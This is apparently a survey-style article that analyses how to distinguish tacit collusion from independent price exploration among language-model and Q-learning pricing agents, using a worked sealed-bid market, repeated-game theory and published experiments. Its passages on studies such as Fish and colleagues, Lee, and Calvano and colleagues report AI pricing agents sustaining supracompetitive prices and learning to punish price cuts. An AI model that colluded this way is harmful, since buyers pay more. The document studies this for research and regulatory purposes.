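# Telling tacit collusion from independent price exploration in repeated sealed-bid markets run by language-model agents

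## The market, the agents and the two explanations

In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without an agreement. Each seller keeps its price up because its rivals would respond to a cut in a way that made the cut unprofitable. In independent price exploration, a seller tries different prices and keeps the ones that earned well, with no plan to reward or punish anyone. Either process can end with every seller charging the same high price round after round, and the price records then look the same.

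The problem is an old one with human sellers. It now arises in practice with software because firms have begun to use large language models, programs trained on text that take written instructions and answer in writing, to set prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, count several airlines and the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the early users of such tools. Several later studies borrow the set-up of their experiments.

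### Sealed bids and Bertrand competition

In each round of a sealed-bid market, every seller submits a price without seeing the others' bids for that round. The buyer takes the lowest bid, and sellers who tie for lowest split the sale equally. Each seller then learns something about the result before the next round. Only what the sellers remember carries over between rounds.

Economists call this market Bertrand competition, after Joseph Bertrand's article of 1883. Firms selling identical goods set their prices simultaneously, and the one with the lowest price serves every customer. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, liken this all-or-nothing demand to an auction, with the lowest price in place of the highest bid. The main difference is uncertainty about costs. A contractor bidding to build a road knows its own costs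 but has to guess its rivals'. In the standard Bertrand game, costs are fixed and the analyst knows them, so an expensive supplier cannot be the explanation for a high bid.

Many experiments use a gentler version in which the goods differ and customers do not all run to the cheapest. Under logit demand, seller *i* sells the quantity

$$q_i = \frac{\exp((a_i - p_i)/\mu)}{\sum_j \exp((a_j - p_j)/\mu) + \exp(a_0/\mu)}$$

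where *p* is a price, *a* the quality of a product, *a*₀ the appeal of buying nothing, and μ the degree to which the goods differ in buyers' eyes. As μ shrinks towards zero the goods become perfect substitutes. With the usual settings (quality 2, cost 1, μ = 0.25), two sellers competing in a single round would each charge about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both products would charge about 1.93. Competition in this market therefore already puts prices well above cost.

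Undercutting also takes less profit from rivals when goods are not identical. In an example from *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four sellers all charge the monopoly price of 2.05. If one cuts its price to 1.50, its profit per round rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08. With identical goods, the rivals would earn nothing.

### A worked market

The example market is small enough to check by hand. It has two sellers, A and B, each with a cost of 4. Every round, one buyer buys one unit at any price up to a ceiling of 10, and the sellers bid in whole numbers. A seller who alone bids lowest, at *p*, earns *p* − 4. If both bid *p*, each earns half of that. A seller who is underbid earns nothing.

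| Both bid | Each earns | One seller undercuts by 1 and earns | Gain from undercutting | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

A one-shot equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of bids where no seller could gain by changing only its own bid in a market that runs once. Raising a bid out of a tie never helps, because it loses the sale, so a tie is an equilibrium unless undercutting is more profitable. Ties at 4, 5 and 6 are all equilibria. At 6, a seller earns the same profit whether it stays in the tie for half of a margin of 2 or undercuts for the whole of a margin of 1. Ties at 7 or above are not equilibria, because undercutting earns more.

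*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. When *n* sellers tie at *k* steps above cost, each earns a margin of *k*/*n* steps, and a seller that undercuts by one step earns *k* − 1. The tie is therefore an equilibrium only if *k* ≤ *n*/(*n* − 1), which allows at most two steps above cost for two sellers and one step for three or more. A third seller in the worked market would therefore rule out the tie at 6.

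Without randomised bids, the worked market has no equilibrium in which A and B bid different amounts. The losing seller could match any winning bid above cost and take half the sale, and a winner bidding at or below cost would do better to raise its bid. Competition alone therefore leads to matching bids, so an observer who sees A and B bid the same amount every round needs to explain only the level of those bids. A supracompetitive price is one above the one-shot equilibrium, whatever its cause, which in the worked market means 7 to 10.

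The price index in the last column puts such levels on a common scale. Here it is (*p* − 4)/(10 − 4), with 0 at cost and 1 at the ceiling, as in the identical-goods market of Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues. The highest equilibrium tie in the worked market, which has seven prices from cost to ceiling, has an index of 0.33. In their market it is only 0.10 for two sellers, because the grid has 21 prices.

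Studies with logit demand usually set the index to 0 at the one-shot equilibrium price and 1 at the monopoly price. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner set 0 at the highest equilibrium, which would lower the index for a tie at 8 from 0.67 to 0.50. Markets with the same index in two studies therefore need not be similar.

Some authors build the index from profits instead. Lee points out that a profit index goes negative both when prices fall below the equilibrium and when they rise so far above the monopoly price that buyers leave, and therefore also reports a price index.

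### What a language-model seller does

The model behind such a seller keeps no memory between calls, so a program has to give it the seller's situation again every round. In Lee's version, a fixed system prompt tells the model that it is the pricing manager of one firm and that its goal is to maximise cumulative profit over the long run. The prompt also gives the number of firms, the cost, the permitted price range and the fact that the game lasts an unknown number of rounds. A second message contains the plan and the insight that the model wrote the round before, followed by a table of the last 20 rounds with all four prices and the seller's own sales and profit. The model returns a price, a new plan and a new insight, with the plan and the insight limited to 40 words each. The program reads the price, computes every firm's sales, adds a row to the table and starts the next round.

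Fish and colleagues, whose design Lee used, show the model the last 100 rounds and ask it to explain its reasoning before it sets a price. Their instructions make long-run profit the top priority and do not suggest retaliating or avoiding price wars. The sellers cannot exchange messages, and nobody tells them that their rival is a computer. Neither study reveals the demand function to the sellers, so each has to discover how much it would gain by charging less.

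Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues tested another arrangement, in which the model receives a summary of its own results and assigns a probability to each price. The program then uses these probabilities to draw bids for the next 25 rounds. A market is in self-play when every seller in it runs the same model or algorithm.

For the worked market, the prompt would include the cost of 4 and the ceiling of 10. A row of the table might contain the round number, two bids of 10, half a unit sold and a profit of 3.

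Studies also differ in what they let sellers see after each round. If all bids are visible, a seller that understands the rules can compute what it would have earned with any other bid. For example, if it and its rival both bid 10 and it earned 3, it can work out that a bid of 9 would have earned it 5. If the market publishes only the winning bid, the loser learns its rival's exact price, while the winner learns only that its rival bid higher. In the most limited setting, each seller sees only its own profit. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner regard this setting as the natural one for large online platforms, where sellers know little about demand or about each other.

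When the lowest price takes the whole market, a seller can learn a good deal from its own profit alone. As Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues note, a seller that makes the full sale at one price would also have made it at any lower price, a seller that sells nothing would also have sold nothing at any higher price, and a split sale means that the rival bid the same. In the worked market, a seller that has been earning 3 at a bid of 10 and suddenly earns 0 can conclude that its rival bid lower. Sellers can therefore still notice an undercut and respond to it when bids are hidden, at least while demand is this steady.

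### Two explanations of the same bids

Suppose A and B have both bid 10 for thirty rounds. Each earned 3 a round, though either could have earned 5 in any round by bidding 9.

One explanation is enforcement, in which rivals respond to undercutting in a way that makes it unprofitable. If A bids 9, it gains 2 in that round. If B then bids 6 and A can do no better than match that bid, A earns 1 a round instead of 3. One such round cancels the gain, and a second leaves A worse off. A seller that foresees this and gives enough weight to later rounds keeps bidding 10.

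Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, count a response as enforcement whatever rule produces it, so it need not involve anything like anger or a threat. A seller that copies its rival's last bid can qualify. Suppose B follows this rule, and A lowers its bid from 10 to 9 and earns 5. In the next round A goes back to 10, but B copies the 9 and A earns nothing. A earns 5 over the two rounds, but would have earned 6 by staying at 10.

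The competing explanation does not require either agent to respond to the other. Suppose A bid 9 in two early rounds, when B bid 6 and 8, and sold nothing. Later A bid 10 when B also bid 10, and earned 3. In A's experience, 9 earns an average of 0 and 10 an average of 3, so A keeps bidding 10. B may have a similar history. A bid of 9 would earn 5 against B's current bid, but A has no record of that and has stopped trying other prices.

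Habit would also explain matching bids at the price ceiling. The ceiling is a focal price, one that stands out to everyone, so sellers can match it without communicating. Two models that each simply name the largest permitted number will tie. Sellers might also bid the ceiling because they misread the rules, for instance by not grasping that the lowest bid takes the whole sale.

A shrewd pair of sellers is harder to tell from an unthinking pair in the worked market than in some experiments, because the price ceiling is also the monopoly price and both pairs would end up at 10. Fish and colleagues told their sellers of a ceiling more than twice the monopoly price, and Lee allowed prices up to 5 where the monopoly price is about 2.05. In those markets, a seller that keeps pricing at the ceiling earns very little, which shows that it is unthinking.

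Some cases are hard to assign to either explanation. A may avoid bidding 9 because it expects a price war, when B would not have noticed and would have kept bidding 10. A's misjudgement then keeps its price up without any enforcement by B, yet A might write at length about retaliation in its private notes.

The explanations differ over one thing that the thirty rounds do not contain: what B would have done after a bid of 9.

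Parallel pricing means only that sellers are observed charging the same or similar prices, whatever the reason. A cartel is a group of sellers who restrain competition by agreement. In tacit collusion, sellers enforce high prices on each other without an agreement. Independent price exploration involves neither agreement nor enforcement. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Tran and Yu, for example, use "cartel" for high prices that sellers enforce on each other, even without an agreement.

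### The dispute over the word "collusion"

The narrow definition comes from the economist Joseph Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2019). It defines collusion as firms' use of strategies that "embody a reward–punishment scheme", which rewards a firm for keeping to the supracompetitive outcome and punishes it for departing. Adapted to the worked market, his simplest example is to bid 10 as long as everyone has bid 10, and to drop to 6 for good once anyone has bid lower. If both sellers follow this rule, neither ever drops, so the punishment never appears in the bids.

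High prices alone do not meet the definition of collusion. Harrington gives the example of firms that lobby the government for a price floor above the competitive level. The regulation would make prices supracompetitive without any firm colluding. For Harrington, collusion requires a causal link between what a firm charges today and what its rivals charge tomorrow. He adds that the firms must share some understanding that they are all using a strategy that creates this link. Courts go further and ask how the firms reached that understanding.

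A broader usage defines collusion by its effect on buyers. Fish and colleagues take "algorithmic collusion" to mean supracompetitive outcomes that learning algorithms produce without humans having designed them to. They borrow the definition from a 2024 paper by Ibrahim Abada, Harrington himself and two others, who offered it as provisional because they thought it was too early for a precise one. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner quote another paper by Abada and colleagues for the reasoning, which is that the prices hurt consumers regardless of the pricing policy or learning method behind them. Lee likewise measures collusion by the share of the monopoly gain that a market captures.

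Some researchers who study high algorithmic prices do not accept this. The computer scientist Jason Hartline argues that some supracompetitive outcomes are better understood as non-competitive behaviour by single firms. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner set out his distinction but keep the broad term "collusion". Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues avoid the term because of its legal connotations and write of "price regimes" instead.

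The broad usage is adequate for measuring harm. The buyer in the worked market pays 10 where competition would have left the price at 6 or below, and so loses at least 4 a round under either explanation. The broad usage is less useful for choosing a remedy. Tran and Yu observe that enforced high prices call for a different remedy than prices that stay high because the sellers misread their market. If A and B never found out that a price of 9 pays 5, replacing either of them with a better-informed seller should bring the price down, and the newcomer would profit from lowering it. If each would punish the other for cutting the price, a better-informed seller has even more reason to stay at 10.

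## What repeated-game theory counts as coordination

Whether the threat of punishment can keep A and B at a price of 10 depends on how much a seller gains immediately by cutting its price, how much it loses later, and how much weight the sellers give to later rounds. Repeated-game theory expresses this comparison as a condition that can be checked for a given market.

### The incentive condition

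Suppose A and B both follow Harrington's rule with a lower fallback, bidding 10 until somebody bids lower and then 5 forever. Economists call such a rule a trigger strategy. The discount factor *d* is the weight a seller gives today to one unit of profit in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and a more patient seller has a higher *d*.

A seller that stays at 10 earns 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*) today. A seller that cuts to 9 earns 5 once and 0.5 in every round after that. Staying at 10 is at least as good if

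$$\frac{3}{1-d} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{0.5\,d}{1-d}$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4.5*d*, so *d* must be at least 4/9, or about 0.44. At *d* = 0.9, staying is worth 30 and cutting is worth 9.5. At *d* = 0.3, staying is worth about 4.3 and cutting is worth about 5.2, so the seller cuts.

After one seller cuts its price, the other sellers must also have an interest in carrying out the threat. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission's competition department, lists this as a separate requirement. A threat to bid 5 meets it, because a tie at 5 is a one-shot equilibrium. If the threat were to bid 3 forever, the punisher would lose money in every round and would do better to stop, so the requirement would not be met.

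The threshold for *d* depends on the punishment. It is 1/2 if the sellers fall back to 6, as in Harrington's version, and 2/5 if they fall back to 4. Ivaldi and colleagues get 1/2 for two sellers in the textbook market, where a seller can take the whole profit by undercutting slightly and a price war leaves both with no profit.

These thresholds are easy to meet. A discount factor of 4/9 corresponds to an interest rate of 125% per round, while a firm that resets its price daily and faces an interest rate of 10% a year has a daily discount factor of about 0.9997. Ivaldi and colleagues stress the speed of price changes because the sooner rivals can react, the less a cheating firm earns before they do. They also note that the US government buys vaccines in bulk, which makes each contract worth more and delays any retaliation.

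### More sellers

With *n* sellers in the worked market, each earns 6/*n* in a tie at 10 and 1/*n* in a tie at 5, while a seller that undercuts alone still earns 5. The condition becomes

$$d \;\ge\; \frac{5n-6}{5n-1}$$

| Sellers | Profit per round at 10 | One-off gain from a cut | Loss in each later round | Lowest *d* that sustains 10 | Textbook threshold, 1 − 1/*n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
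| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.67 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With more sellers, each has a smaller share of sales at the high price. A seller that undercuts the others therefore takes more business from them and has less to lose when the high price collapses.

The condition alone would still let very large groups collude. At a daily discount factor of 0.9997, it would hold for 3,000 sellers, though nobody would expect so many to collude in practice. Ivaldi and colleagues say the number of sellers also matters because a large group has more trouble arriving at the same understanding without talking, though they add that economists have written little on this.

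The number of sellers is also a poor test for telling collusion from independent exploration. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, a study of language-model bidders in repeated Dutch auctions, derives a threshold of this type and reports that bidding became competitive again as the number of bidders rose, consistent with its model. Independent exploration could produce the same pattern, because with ten sellers trying out prices, at least one is much more likely to stumble on a profitable cut than with two.

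### What the folk theorem establishes

The trigger strategy is one of a great many equilibria. In 1986, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a general form of the folk theorem for infinitely repeated games. They showed that for any pattern of average profits that the game can produce and that gives each player more than the minimum the others could hold it to, some equilibrium yields that pattern if the players are patient enough. With more than two players, a technical condition must also hold.

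In the worked market, a seller can always guarantee itself a profit of 0. Sufficiently patient sellers could therefore sustain a tie at 10, at 8 or at 7. They could also sustain an arrangement in which A wins alone at 9 in four rounds out of five and B in the fifth, so that A averages 4 and B averages 1. It is also an equilibrium for both sellers to bid 5 in every round, however patient they are.

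The theorem shows only what is possible. Ivaldi and colleagues say that theory does not predict which equilibrium an industry will reach. The economist Joseph Farrell, writing on trigger strategies, says that the standard results concern how firms stick to a common understanding, and that the theory assumes rather than explains that they have one.

So the condition can rule out enforcement as the explanation for a high price, but can't confirm it. If two sellers have a discount factor of 0.2, the threat of a return to 5 cannot keep them at 10, and something else must explain the price. At 0.95, the threat could keep them there, but other explanations are still possible.

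It is harder to explain how firms could arrive at a shared strategy without talking. Green, Marshall and Marx (2013), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, give examples of markets where firms can reach collusive profits without communicating and of others where they would need to communicate. A tie at a price ceiling looks like an easy case, because the ceiling is a focal price. Agreeing on how to respond to a price cut is harder, since nothing in the market suggests responding with a price of 5 rather than 6, or keeping it there for ever rather than for three rounds. Farrell argues that trigger strategies need careful coordination when firms adopt them on purpose, but that a firm's reactions can also deter price cuts without being intended to, and that such reactions need no coordination.

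### Different strategies, identical records

Suppose A and B have tied at 10 for thirty rounds. A bids 9 in round 31 and returns to 10 in round 32. If A had stayed at 10, it would have earned 6 over these two rounds.

| B's rule | B's bids in rounds 1–31 | B's bid in round 32 | A's profit in rounds 31 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid 10 until somebody bids lower, then 5 for ever | 10 | 5 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
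| Always bid 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Bid 10 until a sale is lost, then bid one below the rival's last bid | 10 | 8 | 5 + 0 = 5 |

Nothing in the first thirty rounds separates the three rules, and thirty thousand rounds would do no better.

Green and Porter (1984) argued in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* that the main practical weakness of the earlier theory was that its incentives are "so perfect that the deterrent mechanisms are never observed". This makes it difficult to tell from market data whether firms are colluding or competing. In their example from competitive bidding, firms take turns winning and each knows that bidding low out of turn would wreck the arrangement, but an outsider would see only a series of monopoly prices.

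A seller that follows B's third rule has no plan to punish. It stayed at 10 out of habit, lost a sale, and then chose the bid that would earn the most if A bid 9 again. A's cut was still unprofitable. A fall in B's price after a cut is therefore weak evidence of a deliberate strategy unless B bids below the level that would maximize its immediate profit. If B expects A to bid 9, its best reply is 8, which would earn 4. A bid of 5 would earn only 1.

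### A known last round

Suppose both sellers know the market closes after round 30. No later round remains for punishment, so either seller can cut its bid to 9 in round 30 without being punished, and both will bid as they would in a market that runs once. If that one-round market has only one equilibrium, B's bid in round 30 will be the same whatever A does in round 29, so A can't be punished for a cut in round 29 either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round back to round 1 and rules out collusion from the start.

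The argument is weaker than it seems, and it fails in the worked market. Ties at 4, 5 and 6 are all one-shot equilibria, so the sellers can use the final rounds to reward each other for not cutting earlier. Both can bid 10 through round 27 and 6 in the last three rounds, but switch to 4 for all remaining rounds if either cuts. A seller that cuts in round 27 gains 2 in that round but loses 1 in each of the last three. Fully rational sellers who know the closing date could therefore hold the price at 10 for 27 of the 30 rounds.

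One could object that the threat to bid 4 is not credible. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic collusion* that, in a similar market, a price one step above cost is never worse than a price at or below cost, and is sometimes better. If the punishment were 5 instead, each final round at stake would be worth only 0.5, so the sellers would need five such rounds and could hold 10 for 25 rounds. With a third seller, a tie at 5 would be the only credible equilibrium, and backward induction would apply in full.

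The argument also requires sellers to know which round is last. If sellers care equally about all rounds but the market closes after each one with some probability, the chance of another round takes the place of *d*. The tie at 10 is then sustainable whenever that chance is at least 4/9, and at 4/9 the market lasts 1.8 rounds on average. Sellers in Lee's experiment know only that the game will end at some point, so they have no known last round to reason back from.

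Real players also don't have to be so exact. If both sellers follow the trigger strategy for thirty rounds, each earns 90. A seller's best response to that strategy is to cut its price only in the last round, which earns it 92. A seller that ignores a gain of about 2%, or doubts that its rival has reasoned through thirty steps, will stay at 10. Roy Radner analysed collusion among such nearly optimal firms with long but finite lives in a 1980 paper that Green and Porter cite.

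When sellers know which round is the last, their bids in it can still be informative. A rival cannot retaliate after the final round, so a seller that bids 10 there has a reason other than fear of retaliation, such as habit or a misreading of the rules. A seller that cuts its bid only in the final round evidently knew that cutting was profitable and held back earlier. That suggests it expected retaliation, though its rival may never have intended any.

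### What sealed bids hide

When demand is steady, a seller that loses a sale can tell that a rival cut its price, even if bids stay secret. This inference becomes unreliable when demand fluctuates, because a seller can then lose a sale without any rival having cut its price.

Ivaldi and colleagues describe a version of the problem from Jean Tirole's 1988 textbook. Each firm sees only its own price and sales, and in some rounds there is no demand. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether a rival cheated or no customer came. If the firms ignore such rounds, any of them can cheat, and the others will attribute their lost sales to low demand. They therefore have to respond to every lost sale with a price war, which should last only long enough to make cheating unprofitable.

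The worked market shows the size of the effect. Suppose that with probability μ no buyer comes, and that after any round without a sale both sellers bid 5 for *T* rounds before returning to 10. Let *W* be the extra value of this scheme, at a time when the price is high, over bidding 5 for ever. Then

$$W = \frac{2.5\,(1-\mu)}{1-(1-\mu)d-\mu d^{\,T+1}}, \qquad \text{and a cut does not pay if} \quad d\,(1-d^{\,T})\,W \ge 2$$

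The 2 is the gain from a cut when a buyer comes, and the left-hand side is what the seller loses by waiting *T* rounds for the high price to return. At *d* = 0.9, the price war must last at least two rounds if 10% of rounds have no buyer, three if 30% have none, and 21 if half have none. If buyers are missing much more often than that, the scheme breaks down, because even an endless war works only if *d*(1 − μ) is at least 4/9.

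In the mildest of these cases, the sellers spend a sixth of all rounds at 5, though neither has ever cheated. Green and Porter reached this conclusion first, in a model where firms choose quantities and observe a market price that also depends on random demand. When the price falls below an agreed trigger, all firms raise output to the competitive level for a fixed time. Every firm knows that the others have kept to the scheme and that weak demand caused the fall. They still raise output, because otherwise no firm would have an interest in keeping to the scheme.

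In Green and Porter's model, price wars recur as part of stable collusion, whereas economists used to read them as a sign that a cartel had broken down. Because high and low prices both appear in the data, a statistician can test the model. Their main example was American rail freight in the 1880s, where Porter's estimates implied roughly one war a year, lasting about ten weeks.

Few sealed-bid markets fit the model well. Green and Porter say it does not suit industries with few, publicly announced transactions, and they give contracts awarded by sealed bid as an example. Where the market publishes every bid, sellers can easily see a price cut and may never need to carry out the threat, so the records are least informative there. In the noisier markets that do produce price wars, independent exploration could also produce price dips, because each seller might try a lower price after a few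 rounds without a buyer at 10. It would be harder to attribute the dips to exploration if both sellers dropped to the same low price and raised their prices together after a regular interval.

What the market publishes also matters. If it announces who won but not the price, sellers have the kind of information that Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) study, where sales are public and prices are private. In *Modeling tacit collusion in auctions* (2008), bidders see only who won in the past. A strategy can single out a bidder only after that bidder has won, and if the strategies never single anyone out, collusion is impossible in that model. Very patient bidders can largely overcome the limits of not communicating.

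*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) warns that revealing more bids could backfire if bidders switch to algorithms that remember recent bids, because they could then learn to collude by taking turns winning. In an auction experiment alongside their pricing study, Fish and colleagues told both bidders after each round whether they had won and what the lowest winning bid would have been. Because there were only two bidders, this revealed each one's bid to the other, so neither could have hidden a deviation.

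### Where the explanations make different predictions

If sellers A and B are enforcing a price of 10, a cut by A should make B bid lower, and by more than B's immediate profit would justify. B may later return to 10. If B bids 10 whatever happens, it won't react to the cut, and if B is exploring prices, it will react only as its own results get worse. For example, if an exploring B remembers thirty rounds at 10 with a profit of 3 each, one round with no sale lowers its average profit only to about 2.9, so B will probably keep bidding 10.

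If A cuts its bid to 9, it gains 2 in that round under either explanation. Over thirty rounds of ties at 10, each seller appears to have passed up 60 if its rival's bids are held fixed. But the rival's bids would have changed under enforcement, so we can't use that figure to tell the two explanations apart. We also have to compare what happens after the cut. Under enforcement, A should end up worse off, while against a stubborn or slow rival it should keep most of the gain.

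*Dependence on patience and memory.* A threat works only on sellers that care about later rounds, and sellers can carry it out only if they remember the price cut or see its effects. Calvano and colleagues use this to separate what they call genuine collusion from spurious collusion, because no punishment scheme can explain a high price when algorithms have no memory or care only about current profit. Expectations about the future can also change while the current round stays the same. If sellers with a discount factor of 0.8 expect business to halve every round, they behave as if the factor were 0.4, which is below 4/9, so an enforced tie at 10 should break down. A pair that bids 10 out of habit would keep doing so. High prices can also persist without patience or memory if they have a second cause. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) found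 that removing memory and most patience in a simulated market ended the punishment of price cuts but did not systematically lower bids, probably because grid bottlenecks gave some generators market power of their own.

*Dependence on who the rival is.* A seller that bids 10 only because it fears how B would respond to a lower bid should cut to 9 once it learns that B is a fixed program that always bids 10, since it can then earn 5 in every round. It should also bid differently against a rival that cannot see or remember its bids. A seller that bids 10 because that bid has been profitable has no reason to change it when the rival changes, until its own profits change.

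## Learning algorithms that reach high prices without coordinating

Before language models set any prices, researchers studied simulated sellers, mostly using an algorithm called Q-learning. Each seller is a program whose whole strategy is a table that gives a price for every situation. If B were such a seller, a researcher could look up what it would have done after a bid of 9, which a record of bids cannot show.

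### How Q-learning sets prices

The table has one row for each situation the seller can recognise and one column for each price it can charge. If a situation is the pair of bids in the last round, a seller in the worked market needs 49 rows and 7 columns. Each cell holds an estimate of the seller's discounted profit from now on if it charges that price in that situation.

In each round, the seller goes to the row for the last pair of bids. Usually it charges the price with the highest value in that row, but with some probability it explores by picking a price at random. Exploration normally becomes rarer over time. After the round, the seller updates the one cell it used:

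$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,p) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + d\,\max_{p'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',p')\right]$$

Here *s* is the situation, *p* the price charged, π the profit, *s*′ the next situation and *d* the discount factor. The learning rate α is the weight on new experience.

Suppose A's value for bidding 10 after a tie at 10 is 20, the highest in its row, with *d* = 0.9 and α = 0.15. A and B tie at 10 again and A earns 3. The new value is 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × (3 + 18) = 20.15. Further ties move it towards 30, the value of tying at 10 for ever. The value for bidding 9 in the same row doesn't change, however often A ties at 10.

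A single Q-learner in a stable environment will find the best strategy if it explores enough. Two sellers that learn at the same time have no such guarantee, because each one's environment changes as the other learns.

### The case for learned punishment

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) paired Q-learning sellers in a logit market. Each seller had 15 possible prices, ranging from just below the one-shot equilibrium to just above the monopoly price, and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous round, so its Q-table had 3,375 cells. The sellers knew nothing about demand and could not communicate. The researchers ran 1,000 markets for each combination of learning and exploration rates, and treated learning as complete when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. This took between about 400,000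 and several million rounds.

Depending on the settings, the sellers gained on average 70% to 90% of the difference between equilibrium and monopoly profit. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, the average was 85%. Only 28% of those markets ended with both sellers charging the same constant price. Another 37% ended with constant but different prices, and in the rest, prices cycled.

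The researchers then looked for evidence of punishment. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and the coarse price grid alone could account for up to 12%. Sellers without memory also priced close to the competitive level.

They also forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, to the price that would earn it the most in that round, and then let both sellers follow their learned strategies. The rival lowered its price in the next round, and both then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. The cut left the deviating seller worse off in more than 95% of cases. Where both sellers had settled at 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 however large the cut was, and the deviating seller lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit on average.

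After a small price cut, both sellers set prices below the reduced price before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that a system drifting mechanically back to its resting point would not overshoot in this way. The deviating seller also lowered its price as soon as it regained control of it, even though its rival had charged the high price in the previous round. The researchers take this as a sign that the seller anticipated the punishment.

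Their study became the standard example of learned punishment, although researchers still dispute how much such responses prove. The punishment depended on a stable market. When another seller entered and left at random, the profit gain fell below 60% and price cuts were profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

The same paper cites an older result that punishment can't explain. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak simulated Q-learning firms that choose quantities instead of prices. The firms held back output, which raises the price. They held back even more when they had no memory and cared only about current profit, even though such firms cannot punish anyone. Calvano and colleagues suspect that these firms had failed to learn what was best for them.

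### Too little exploration

This kind of failure takes only three rounds in the worked market. Suppose A and B each record their average profit from each bid, count untried bids as 0, and don't record each other's bids. They experiment for three rounds and then always make the bid with the highest average.

| Round | A bids | B bids | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
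| 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3 |

A's average earnings are now 0 for a bid of 9, 2 for a bid of 6 and 3 for a bid of 10. B's are 2 for a bid of 8 and 3 for a bid of 10. Both bid 10 from round 4 on, and each tie earns them 3, so their averages for that bid stay the same. A would now earn 5 by bidding 9, but it stopped bidding 9 after trying it once and earning nothing, because B happened to bid 8 in that round.

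More trials make this mistake less likely. If B picks among its seven prices at random, a bid of 9 earns nothing with probability 5/7. The chance that it earns nothing in every trial is 19% with five trials and 0.1% with twenty.

Even unlimited trials would not be enough if they all took place while B was still bidding at random. Against a random rival, a bid of 7 earns 1.5 on average, more than any other bid, and a bid of 6 earns about 1.29. Both sellers therefore choose 7 when exploration ends. A tie at 7 pays each seller 1.5, which matches the average it had recorded, so neither changes its bid. A bid of 6 would now earn 2, but the recorded average for 6 comes from when the rival was bidding at random. To discover this, a seller has to keep exploring after its rival has settled on 7.

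Studies of Q-learning disagree about the effect of exploration. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin attribute the seemingly collusive outcomes of independent Q-learners to imperfect exploration. Later work by Abada and others found no collusion once sellers explored enough, according to a summary by Bichler and colleagues in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*. Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, found that profits tended to be highest when exploration was extensive and learning slow.

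In the setting they examined most closely, a seller that knew its rival's final strategy could have raised its discounted profit by only 0.2% on average. In the three-round example, A could raise its profit by two thirds by bidding 9. Both markets have high prices, but only the example's high prices depend on a seller missing a large gain.

### Locking in a high price for ever

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that Q-learning sellers get stuck at a high price with positive probability, even when they remember the last round. The sellers start with every Q-value at zero and explore until a deadline. While exploring, they may choose any price but are more likely to choose one with a higher Q-value. After the deadline, they always charge the price with the highest Q-value.

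Suppose A and B both happen to bid 10 in every round of exploration. The value of bidding 10 after a tie at 10 becomes positive, while the value of bidding 9 stays at 0 because nobody has tried it. After the exploration deadline, both sellers keep bidding 10 forever and never try 9, which would correct its value. With two rounds of exploration in the worked market, the chance that all four bids are 10 is (1/7)⁴, or 1 in 2,401.

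This is only a lower bound on the chance of lock-in, not an estimate of how often it happens in practice, because it counts a single path. The same argument works for any other price that earns both sellers a profit, including a competitive one. Chance during exploration can therefore decide whether the market ends up at 10 or 6.

Chica and colleagues also describe learned tables that contain a punishment, such as a trigger strategy that sets the competitive price after any outcome except a tie at 10. Once sellers with such tables have settled at 10, a regulator could distinguish them from sellers whose tables contain none by reading the tables. A regulator that looked only for punishment would miss the high prices of sellers who never learned that undercutting is profitable.

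The underlying problem can arise even when a seller has no rivals. Chica and colleagues trace it to a 1974 paper by Michael Rothschild about a seller that learns about demand by trying prices. Even if this seller experiments optimally, it may settle permanently on a price that does not maximize profit.

### Learning only from the price charged

In the three-round example, A updates only its estimate for the bid it made. Economists call this asynchronous learning. In synchronous learning, a seller also works out what every other bid would have earned and updates its estimates for all of them.

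John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes compared asynchronous and synchronous learning algorithms in simulated price competition. According to Chica and colleagues' summary of the results, asynchronous learners could sustain prices close to the monopoly level, while synchronous learners priced competitively.

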